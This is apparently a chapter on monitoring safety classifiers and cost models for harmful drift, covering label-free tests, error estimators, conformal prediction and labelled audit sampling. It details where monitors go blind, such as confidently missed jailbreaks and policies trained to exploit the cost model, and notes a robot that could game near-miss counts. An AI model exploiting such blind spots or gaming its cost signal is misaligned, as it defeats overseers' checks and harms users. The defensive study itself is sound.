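The DeepMind researchers built their long attacks themselves, so they knew that one of their probes missed 99% of them. An operator has no labels for live traffic and may wait weeks for reviewers to produce some. Until then, a monitor can use only the inputs, the classifier's internal representations of them, and its scores. It compares these with a reference sample from a period when the classifier worked, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. None of these quantities shows whether a verdict was right, so every such monitor depends on the assumption that what it measures is related to the classifier's errors.

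### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) proposed using such tests to expose silent failures. The method compresses each input to a few numbers and tests whether those numbers are distributed differently in the source and target data. The paper compared several kinds of compression on two sets of small images, with simulated shifts such as added noise and missing classes. The classifier's own output worked best overall, even when the label-shift assumption did not hold.

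For a continuous score, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maximum over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|

where F(z) is the share of scores at or below z. If 90% of source scores but only 70% of recent ones are below 0.2, D is at least 0.20. The alarm sounds when D is larger than chance would explain. If the classifier has several outputs, each gets its own test at a stricter level. With 32 outputs and a 5% overall false alarm rate, each test has to be significant at about 0.16%.

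A harm classifier usually has a single score, so this monitor is very cheap. But it is weak against rare harm. Suppose a fraction a of recent inputs is new and the rest look as before. Then

D = a · maximum over z of |F_new(z) − F_source(z)| ≤ a

An attack that makes up 1% of traffic can therefore raise D to at most 0.01, however extreme its scores. A single test at the 5% level needs about 37,000 scores in each sample for a gap that small to cross the threshold. If the classifier misses the attack, the new scores resemble those of ordinary harmless inputs, so D stays near zero at any sample size.

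Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole representations instead of scores. It uses a similarity k, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ come from the source, and y and y′ from the target. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel. To set a threshold, the monitor pools the two samples, shuffles them many times and recomputes the statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. MMD can reveal an attack that the classifier scores as harmless if the attack's representation is unusual, but the test loses power as the number of dimensions grows.

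Any compression can also hide a shift by giving different inputs the same output. Rabanser and colleagues expected this to be very rare unless someone was looking for such inputs, and did not offer their method as a defence against attackers. Their expectation is less safe for a policy trained against ĉ, because training favours behaviour that ĉ can't distinguish from harmless behaviour.

### Score monitors on safety classifiers

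Leong tested a running KS monitor on four safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and the smaller DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. After every prompt, the monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. Because repeated checks make false alarms more likely, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

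Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, requests in Singlish, long texts with a harmful passage, public jailbreaks, or requests with a machine-optimised suffix. Combining four classifiers, five shifts, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 test cells. A cell counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a paired stream without a shift raised no alarm.

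By this standard the monitor succeeded in 86.8% of cells, and with a window of 100 the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the other 106 cells failed because of false alarms rather than missed shifts. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. DeBERTa's monitor took 28 prompts to react to paraphrases and Llama Guard's took 70, but for suffixes DeBERTa's took 37 and Llama Guard's took 28.

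These results provide little evidence about whether the monitor can detect a failing classifier. The streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed greatly. Leong states that the benchmark measures whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. For example, the test program cut every long text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300. The monitor still raised alarms, after 24 to 47 prompts on average.

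A gradual or partial change is harder to detect. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, shifted prompts had to make up 20% of traffic before the KS monitor detected them in at least 80% of runs. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, reached that detection rate when only 4% of traffic was shifted, but it needed about 930 prompts. But CUSUM may not be usable on real traffic. When Leong varied the harmless traffic, its false alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and stayed near 6.6% in another run of what was nominally the same experiment. The difference is unexplained.

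Varied traffic also made the KS monitor less reliable. Adding code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts raised its false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this test only on DeBERTa, but recalibration takes little effort and is probably worthwhile for any classifier.

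Leong also ran MMD on the classifiers' representations. It detected all 120 shifted streams in the first full window of 100 prompts, with false alarm rates between 0% and 10%. The detection delay was the same for every shift, so it did not indicate how serious each one was.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Traffic changes constantly, and most changes don't make a classifier less accurate. Accuracy falls only if a larger share of inputs comes from regions where the classifier is wrong, whereas a two-sample test detects shifts anywhere in the input distribution.

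Rabanser and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which people label the recent inputs that a domain classifier ranks as most typical of the target, then check whether the cost model gets them right. If it does, the shift is probably benign. This needs some labels, but far fewer than a random sample would if the new inputs are rare. Other monitors are designed to estimate the harm without any target labels.

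### Confidence-based estimates

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method from 2022, does not require calibrated scores. It finds the confidence threshold below which the share of source inputs equals the source error rate, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below that threshold. For example, if the source error is 3% and 3% of source inputs have a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 8% of target inputs fall below it, the estimated target error is 8%.

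The accuracy of ATC's estimate depends on how closely low confidence tracks error. In the earlier example of coded slang, the estimated error would not rise, and could even fall, if the classifier was confident that the messages it missed were harmless. Noisy embeddings can cause the same problem, because confidence stays high.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, adapted ATC into a running monitor for Llama Guard 3. The monitor raised an alarm on all 90 test streams that had no drift. A small rise in the share of low-confidence inputs, from 6.1% in the calibration data to 7.3% in the later traffic, was enough to trigger it. The streams were redrawn from one underlying stream, so these are not 90 independent failures, and ATC was not designed for continuous monitoring. Sandoval and Topcu also prove that averaging calibrated estimates gives the true accuracy, but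 only while the estimates remain calibrated on current traffic, and a shift that damages the classifier can easily damage its calibration too.

### Disagreement between models

Other monitors use a second model, like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, to raise alarms. If that model's predictions can easily differ from the classifier's on new inputs while still matching them on source data, the classifier may be wrong about the new inputs.

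A cost model may be right even when a second model disagrees with it. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley et al., 2024) gives the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs all move to one side without crossing the true boundary. A second model can tilt its boundary so that it still fits the source data but cuts through the new data. It then disagrees with the classifier, which has made no mistakes. In the paper's tests on health data, a disagreement monitor called Detectron detected up to 98% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Given 1,000 inputs from before any shift had begun, it raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 tests.

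*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a monitor for TabPFN and TabICL, two models that classify rows of a table after reading labelled examples, without further training. CALD briefly trains a model's final layers to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a set of labelled source examples. These aims conflict less when the new inputs are unfamiliar, so the loss on the labelled examples ends up lower than it would with familiar inputs. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs on source batches.

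Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other methods on 14 shifts, including one in online comments labelled for toxicity. Seven shifts reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and counted as harmful. The other seven reduced it less or improved it. The table shows average results for each group.

| Monitor | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
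| Two-sample test on predicted probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| Highest predicted probability | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

MMD raised an alarm every time on an income dataset where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points, while CALD raised none. Overall, CALD had a somewhat better balance than plain confidence with TabICL, but not with TabPFN. The researchers chose CALD's learning rates for this comparison partly by using known shifted data, which an operator would not have. They prove that the false alarm rate is at most about 7% when the settings are fixed in advance. Their theorem about detecting shifts is less useful, because its main condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

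In a separate test with TabPFN, requiring a drop in confidence as well as a CALD alarm increased how often the method correctly raised no alarm from 50% to 83% on average, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The combination would suppress true alarms if the model were wrong but confident.

To test CALD on concept shift, Nguyen and colleagues left the inputs unchanged and permuted the correct labels, which reduced accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of ten datasets, CALD's detection AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. The exception was a dataset where their sampling had slightly altered the inputs. No monitor that uses only inputs and predictions could do better, because of the two-worlds problem. Nguyen and colleagues also list pure label shift, adversarial inputs, inputs from new classes and engineering errors as outside CALD's scope. In their tests,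 CALD still detected label shift well on seven of ten datasets, where the change in class shares visibly changed the mix of inputs.

Models can also agree and all be wrong, as happened with the world models in Cao and Bansal's slippery-floor test. The monitor that caught that failure has a guarantee only for runs like its calibration runs, so the evidence that it works on an unfamiliar floor is experimental.

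### Predicting errors with a second model

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model, the error estimator, to predict how wrong the first will be on each input. The estimator only has to rank most large errors above small ones, even if it predicts their sizes poorly. Using labelled source data, they choose a threshold above which the estimator flags an input as a likely large error. They search for thresholds that catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

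The monitor then follows the flag rate on live inputs. The version that worked best raises an alarm when

flag rate now − false flags on source > correct flags on source + margins

with both source terms measured as shares of all source inputs. Together they make up the source flag rate, so the alarm amounts to a significant rise in the flag rate. The margins allow for sampling error and stay valid however often the operator checks, a property that the method takes from an earlier test that needs labels.

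The proof that false alarms are rare assumes that false flags don't become more common after a shift. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in about half of their experiments. In the other half, the share of all inputs that were falsely flagged often rose by less than one percentage point, which is small enough to have little effect.

But the estimator can also fail in the other direction, where the proof gives no protection. Suppose that large errors occur on 10% of source inputs. The estimator flags 80% of these, plus 2% of all inputs by mistake, so the flag rate is 10%. A new kind of harm then replaces a tenth of the traffic. The classifier makes large errors on all of it, and the estimator, which was not trained on anything like it, flags none of it. The true rate of large errors rises from 10% to 19%, while the flag rate falls to 9%. The monitor raises no alarm because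 the shift has broken the estimator as well as the classifier.

To test the method, Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on US census data from individual states in 2014 and ran them on data from other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. The researchers counted any rise in error, however small, as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may not have mattered much.

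### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

Sandoval and Topcu use error prediction both to monitor harm classifiers and to correct their verdicts. Their method, regime-conditional verification, applies two linear probes to the classifier's internal state, one to estimate whether a "safe" verdict is wrong and one to estimate whether an "unsafe" verdict is. These are different errors, since the first misses harm and the second blocks something harmless. The system reverses a verdict if the probe gives it less than a 50% chance of being right. Separate probes agreed better with the operator's policy than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

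Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harm that the classifiers had missed. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, they caught 70%, while the false alarm rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the labels for the policy. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels instead, agreement improved in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset and fell in two. The larger fall was for WildGuard, from 98.7% to 95.7%. The probes bring a classifier's judgments closer to those of whoever labelled their training data, which is an improvement only if the labeller's judgments are better than the classifier's.

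Probes that saw only the classifier's score caught 10 to 48 percentage points less of the missed harm. Sandoval and Topcu explain that the classifier usually gives missed harm a confident safe score, which also leaves confidence-based monitors little signal for detecting it.

The system detects drift by counting how often the probes' estimates fall below each of two fixed levels and applying a cumulative-sum test to each count. Sandoval and Topcu added items from a harm category that the probes had not trained on to a stream of ordinary traffic, raising their share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran this test ten times for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 420 items from the new category would have arrived. At the error rates reported for these categories, the classifier would have passed about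 45 to 170 harmful items among them.

An ordinary KS test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100, at a median share of 13.4%. It raised no alarms on the 90 streams without drift, while the probes raised 14. The probes were slightly faster but less reliable, and the KS test might have matched their speed with a lower threshold.

The KS test has no way to repair the system, but regime-conditional verification tries to. After an alarm, it obtains 300 new labels, refits the probes, and tests them on 300 more. It tries up to four times before recommending that the operator retrain the classifier. In 79 of 100 trials, the refitted system came within five points of its earlier performance on both missed harm and false alarms. The median number of labels used across all trials was 600. But in 35 of the 79 cases, refitting did not improve the detection rate, so the old probes may often have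 been good enough.

Repeated repairs can also make the monitor less sensitive, because each one adds the latest attack to the reference sample. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of attacks on the same system. Two sequences ended when a new category of attack set off no alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up 43% of the reference traffic in one and 54% in the other. Without an alarm, the system requested no labels, so nobody could tell whether the new category was doing harm.

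### Conformal prediction and its collapse

After an alarm, an operator may want the classifier to abstain when it is unsure. Conformal prediction is a standard way to decide when to abstain. It gives each labelled calibration example a nonconformity score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. With 300 examples and a target coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 271st smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system abstains.

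If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the prediction set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This share is called coverage. Like accuracy, it is an average over all inputs, so it can be high even when the sets often miss the correct label for rare harms.

The guarantee fails under covariate shift, but reweighting the calibration examples by the density ratio can restore it. Tibshirani and colleagues proved this in 2019 for known ratios. Leong estimated the ratios with a domain classifier on the safety classifiers' embeddings and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, the domain classifier separated source from target perfectly. It treated every calibration example as certain to come from the source, so all 300 received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the correction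 had almost no effect.

The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, would not have revealed this collapse. It was 300 out of 300, which normally indicates that reweighting has reduced precision only slightly.

Part of the apparent separation between source and target came from overfitting. With hundreds of dimensions and only a few hundred examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups. Leong checked this by randomly splitting harmless examples into a fake source and a fake target. On Text-Moderation's 768-dimensional embeddings, the domain classifier had 94% accuracy on its training examples, but its AUC on held-out examples was 0.53, about the level of guessing. Testing the domain classifier on held-out data would therefore reveal this overfitting.

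Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios raised coverage on public jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and at 128 both models' weights did. Leong did not measure coverage on the other shifts after this reduction.

Even these gains are hard to interpret. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the shifted ones harmful, so this was not the covariate shift that the theorem covers. Leong also did not record how often the prediction sets contained both labels. A system that almost always includes both can reach high coverage while abstaining on nearly everything.

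### What each monitor can see

The table shows which shifts can set off each monitor. None of these studies trained a policy against the model being monitored, so the last column is inferred from how the monitors work.

| Monitor | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift with unchanged inputs | Policy-induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on scores | Visible if scores change, whether or not accuracy falls | Visible if the change is large and the classifier separates the classes | Invisible | May show only falling scores, which look like an improvement |
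| MMD on representations | Visible if representations change, whether or not accuracy falls | Visible if harmful and harmless inputs have different representations | Invisible | Probably shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether it is harmful |
| Confidence-based accuracy estimate | Visible if confidence falls along with accuracy | Visible if the share of low-confidence inputs changes | Invisible | Invisible if the cost model confidently scores the missed harm as harmless |
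| Disagreement between models | Often visible, with false alarms on benign shifts | Visible if the mix of inputs changes enough | Invisible | Visible only if the new behaviour looks unfamiliar to the models |
| Learned error estimator | Visible if new errors resemble past ones | Visible if inputs that the estimator flags become more common | Invisible until someone supplies new labels | Invisible if the policy finds errors that the estimator also misses |

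## Measuring the real violation rate with labelled samples

Label-free monitors can help teams decide when to look more closely at a cost model, but measuring how often the model is wrong requires labels. Many review teams label only the cases the model flagged. This lets them measure false alarms but not missed harm, because the missed cases are among those the model accepted.

Doctors face the same problem when they give a definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this makes the first test's detection rate look too high. If nobody with a negative result gets the definitive test, the study records no missed cases and the detection rate appears to be 100%.

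Reports from users and staff reveal some accepted cases, but not a representative sample. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran a monitor on tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a subtle case. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured prevalence of violations.

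*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled only 6 of 27 harmful posts (22%) in one check. With so few posts, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 42%, but even 42% is low. The paper notes that moderators usually review only content that someone has reported or a system has surfaced.

### How many accepted cases to label

Suppose a cost model accepts 950,000 cases, and reviewers label a random sample of 3,000 of them and find no harm. If a share q of the accepted cases were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^3,000, which is 5% when q is about 0.1%. The 95% upper confidence limit on q is therefore about 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of labels. At that limit, the accepted cases could still include about 950 harmful ones.

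The missed-harm rate implied by up to 950 missed cases depends on how many harmful cases the model caught. If reviewers confirmed 9,000 harmful cases among the flagged ones, the rate is at most about 10%. If they confirmed only 450, it could be as high as 68%.

The same sample size is enough to detect a large change. If the harmful share of accepted cases rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the expected number of harmful cases in 3,000 labels rises from 3 to 15. An alarm set to sound at eight or more would sound about 1% of the time at the old rate and 98% of the time at the new one. If the share only doubled, to 0.2%, the alarm would sound 26% of the time.

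Estimating the missed-harm rate requires enough harmful examples. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 of them give a margin of error of about ±8.5 percentage points for a scanner that detects 85% of harmful examples. At a prevalence of 0.05%, finding 100 by random sampling would take about 200,000 labels. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found in simulations that statistical corrections cannot make up for a shortage of missed cases. In one of its examples, doctors had verified the disease status of only 97 of 6,745 patients with negative tests. The paper suggests planning from the start to verify a random sample of such patients.

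Automated labelling makes very large samples practical. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates the rates of 19 kinds of failure from roughly 200,000 or more production conversations per model. In a sample of 100,000, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

They also tested whether outsiders could get similar estimates by having the models answer prompts from public chats collected in 2023 and 2024. About 95% of these estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected to agents than for the rest, probably because the old chats contain little tool use. An audit sample therefore has to come from the model's current traffic.

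### Sampling where errors are likely

When reviewers sample cases at random, most of the ones they label are obviously harmless. They can instead label more of the accepted cases that score close to the threshold or on which two models disagree. They weight each label by the inverse of the chance that its case was selected, so that the extra borderline cases do not distort the total.

Suppose 50,000 of the 950,000 accepted cases are borderline, and these include 900 of the 950 missed cases. Reviewers label 1,500 borderline cases and 1,500 of the other 900,000. Each borderline label represents about 33 cases, and each of the others represents 600. The estimated number of missed cases has a standard error of about 240, compared with 550 if reviewers label 3,000 accepted cases chosen at random. Random sampling would need about 15,000 labels to be as precise.

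Concentrating labels on borderline cases helps little if the models confidently accept many violations. If they confidently accepted 450 of the 950 missed cases, the standard error would be about 535, hardly better than for random sampling. Reviewers who labelled only borderline cases would leave those 450 out of their estimate however many labels they collected. Some of the sample must therefore remain purely random so that reviewers can find new kinds of harm that every model confidently accepts.

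Pinterest's daily audit sets each item's sampling weight to

weight = views × (risk score + ε)

where the small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. In three policy areas, adding the risk score to the weights raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power went too far and made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the plain score, because a few rarely sampled items received enormous weights.

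When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed almost unbiased, but the intervals widened by up to 63%. However, unbiased estimates are only correct on average over many samples. If a new kind of harm has scores near zero and ε is tiny, most samples will contain none of it and give an estimate that is too low, while the rare sample that contains it will give one that is far too high.

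Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine targeted labelling with a model's predictions. Their estimate of the average label is

average over all cases of [f(x) + (y − f(x)) · ξ/π(x)]

where f(x) is the prediction, y is the true label, π(x) is the chance of selecting the case, and ξ is 1 for selected cases and 0 for the rest. The method selects uncertain cases more often and relies on the predictions where the model is confident. A confident error then causes the most noise. If a harmful case has a prediction of 0 and a selection chance of 0.001, it usually adds nothing to the total, but one time in 1,000 it counts as 1,000 cases.

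Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show that targeted sampling can give less precise estimates than random sampling when the model's uncertainty estimates are poor. This happened when a model chose which respondents to label in survey data from after the 2020 US election. They propose mixing the two methods, moving closer to random sampling when the uncertainty estimates are unreliable. In tests that included estimating the share of headlines containing misinformation, the mixture was essentially never worse than either method alone.

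The simplest mixture is (1 − ρ)π + ρπ_random, with ρ between 0 and 1. A geometric mixture gave more precise results in tests, but the simple one may suit safety audits better because every case's chance of selection is at least ρ times the random rate. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a smoother rule for choosing cases.

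Reviewers also need to record how they chose each case. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that labels from near the decision boundary make a model look worse than it is, and that thresholds fitted to them will not suit the full stream of data. Reviewers can correct for this later if they know the probability that each case would be selected.

### Sequential risk monitoring

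An operator who tests a fresh sample every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Pooling all the labels and testing again after each new one also inflates the false alarm rate, since each test is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated data to show how repeated checks affect an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong at that rate when they checked it once at a fixed sample size. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks keeps that share to at most 10%, but makes the test slower to detect real changes.

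Their own monitor tests the null hypothesis

R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol

where R_S and R_T are the expected losses on source and target, and ε_tol is the rise that the operator is willing to tolerate. In an audit of accepted cases, the loss is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. A change in the inputs that does not raise the loss by more than ε_tol counts as benign, so the monitor avoids the main weakness of two-sample tests.

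To allow constant checking, the monitor uses a confidence sequence, a series of lower bounds L₁, L₂, … that all hold at once:

P(R_T ≥ L_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ_T

The monitor raises an alarm when L_t exceeds U_S + ε_tol, where U_S is an upper bound on the source loss that fails with probability at most δ_S. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ_S + δ_T, however often the operator checks. An ordinary confidence bound in place of L_t would give a guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. Labels can arrive late or in batches.

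In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed batches of 50 handwritten digits to an image classifier and tolerated a rise of 10 percentage points in its error rate. Shifting the digits to a different position was the only distortion they tried that consistently set off the alarm, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored how often a classifier's prediction sets missed the correct label. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the densest fog consistently set off the alarm.

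These tolerances are much larger than most missed-harm shares, so the choice of confidence bound matters more for harm models. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance of the losses, gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 source labels at δ_S = 0.05, which is 39 times a harmful share of 0.1%. Bounds that adapt to the variance are much tighter, and in simulations with up to 2,000 target labels they detected harmful shifts more often and with fewer labels. But even the best bound cannot establish that the harmful share is much below 0.3% when 1,000 labelled samples include no harmful ones.

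If the target keeps changing, the monitor tracks the average loss since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose 0.1% of accepted cases are harmful for 100 weeks, and the share then jumps to 0.5%. The running average takes about 33 more weeks to reach 0.2%, even if the operator knows the exact rate every week.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) presents a method that avoids this by computing a second confidence sequence, which starts from the latest observation and works backwards. The method raises an alarm when the two sequences no longer overlap. In one simulated run, the average of noisy measurements rose from 0 to 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later. The delay grows with the inverse square of the change, so detecting a rise half as large takes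 about four times as many labels. Unlike the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas, this method will eventually raise false alarms, though the operator can choose how far apart they are on average.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

An operator may have a few labels from people and a cheap automated labeller that can read everything. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them in one estimate:

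risk = η · (average predicted loss on unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − η · predicted loss) on labelled cases

The first term uses the automated labels, and the second corrects for their errors. Suppose η = 1 and the automated labeller marks 0.30% of the unlabelled accepted cases as harmful. In a random sample of 3,000 other accepted cases, people mark nine as harmful (0.30%) and the automated labeller marks six (0.20%). The correction adds 0.10 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.40%. The human labels alone would have given 0.30%, but the automated labeller's lower rate in the sample suggests that the sample happened to contain less harm than usual.

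The estimate is unbiased even if the automated labeller is poor, provided that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample. A poor labeller saves fewer human labels. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the automated labeller, and its best value is proportional to the covariance between the predicted and true losses. If the labeller accepts every case that the cost model missed, its predictions contain no information about missed harm, and η should be zero. The monitor estimates η from earlier data and uses the combined estimate in a confidence sequence like the one above.

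Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In the first test, they gradually added noise to photographs until an image classifier's error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no labels from the target raised no alarm during the test.

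The second test monitored a small language model answering questions that became harder from step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and step 530 without them. Predictions shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the first test and from 250 to 220 in the second. These reductions are modest, and the monitor still needed hundreds of true labels.

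Alarms came sooner with a better automated labeller. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and at step 509 with a small Qwen model. All of these delays come from monitors with a permitted false alarm rate of 25%, and a stricter limit would make them longer.

### Auditing a policy during training

An audit needs fewer labels when a policy is training against the cost model, because optimisation can make missed harm much more common. In the best-of-n example, the chosen replies always had a learned cost of zero. The table treats each strength of selection as a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) and adds the expected result of labelling 300 replies.

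| Replies compared (n) | Learned cost | True harmful share | Harmful replies expected among 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0% | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 65.1% | 195 |

On a plot of both costs at each checkpoint, the learned cost stays flat while the audited cost climbs. The distance between the lines estimates the constraint gap. A stricter cost limit may be enough if the gap is wide but steady. A widening gap is a reason to stop training, or to label more of the current policy's replies and retrain the cost model.

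Developers should choose the stopping rule before they see the results. With ten checkpoints and a tolerated harmful share of 1%, they could stop if any checkpoint gives nine or more harmful replies in a sample of 300. If every checkpoint were exactly at the tolerated level, the chance of stopping would be about 4% over the whole run. A checkpoint with a true harmful share of 5% would trigger a stop about 96% of the time. Testing each checkpoint separately keeps the early, safer ones from lowering the measured share.

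Developers should draw the sample from all of a checkpoint's replies, including flagged ones, because false alarms also affect the constraint gap. They should count misses and false alarms separately, since they can cancel out in an average. If the learned cost has no natural unit, as in Safe RLHF, developers can compare the share of replies that people judge harmful with the share that the cost model scores above zero.

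Developers cannot measure the cost model's remaining error with the same labels they used to retrain it or to choose a checkpoint. If they audit ten checkpoints and pick the one with the fewest violations, its low count is probably partly luck, so they need to audit it again on a fresh sample before release.

### Contacts and near misses

With robots, an audit can often record the outcome directly. A contact sensor can detect collisions, and a separate tracking system can measure how close the robot came to people and objects. But serious collisions may be too rare to count. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once per 10,000 hours, an operator would need about 30,000 hours without a serious collision. If near misses were 50 times as common, the operator could estimate their rate with the same relative precision in a fiftieth of the time.

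Near misses are themselves a stand-in for collisions. A robot trained to stay just outside the distance that counts as a near miss could lower the count without becoming safer, so the operator has to keep checking that collisions fall when near misses do.

The measurement also has to be independent of the cost model's inputs. If the robot's camera cannot detect a glass table, a distance calculated from its images will not reveal a near miss either, but a contact sensor will register a collision. School bus cameras provided this kind of independent evidence about Waymo's cars.

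### When the audit labels are wrong

Some harm appears long after the event, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong with advice that injures someone a month later. If only half of all harmful outcomes are found within 30 days, last month's cases will look about twice as safe as older ones. Operators can avoid this by comparing cases of the same age, for example by counting only the harm found within 30 days of each case. This delays the result by a month, and the count still misses harm that takes longer to appear.

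Labellers also disagree about harm that is visible immediately. The Bluesky study examined 50 posts that carried a moderation label although most of its annotators had judged them safe. Some were replies whose tone the annotators could not judge because they had not seen the surrounding conversation. Annotators also disagreed substantially about labels such as "rude" and "intolerant". More context would help annotators judge tone, but their disagreement about labels may reflect real differences in what people consider harmful.

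Reviewers also make mistakes. If 0.1% of accepted cases are harmful and reviewers wrongly mark another 0.2% as harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three real cases and six false alarms. A second reviewer can check those nine quickly. Finding harm that the first reviewer missed is much more work, because it means rereading some of the other 2,991. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which audited a detector of changes to security rules, used one human rater and says the most valuable improvement would be a second rater on part of the sample.

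A change in the definition of harm can look like a change in behaviour. If the measured harmful share rises from 0.1% to 0.5% just after a policy update, reviewers should relabel a sample from before the update under the new policy. If that sample also gives 0.5%, the new definition explains the rise. For this reason, Pinterest tracks versions of its policies and labelling instructions and periodically relabels past samples.

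Automated labellers don't always follow the definition they receive. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that language models sometimes relied on broad ideas of safety instead of the stated criterion. They might flag a sensitive item that the criterion permits.

A more serious problem arises when the labeller and the cost model miss the same cases. Suppose the cost model catches 450 of 500 harmful cases, and an automated labeller recognises 441 of those 450 but only 10 of the 50 that the cost model missed. Although the labeller detects 90% of harmful cases overall, an audit that relied on it would put the cost model's missed-harm rate at about 2% instead of 10%. To detect this error, people have to label a random sample of the cases that both the cost model and the labeller accepted.

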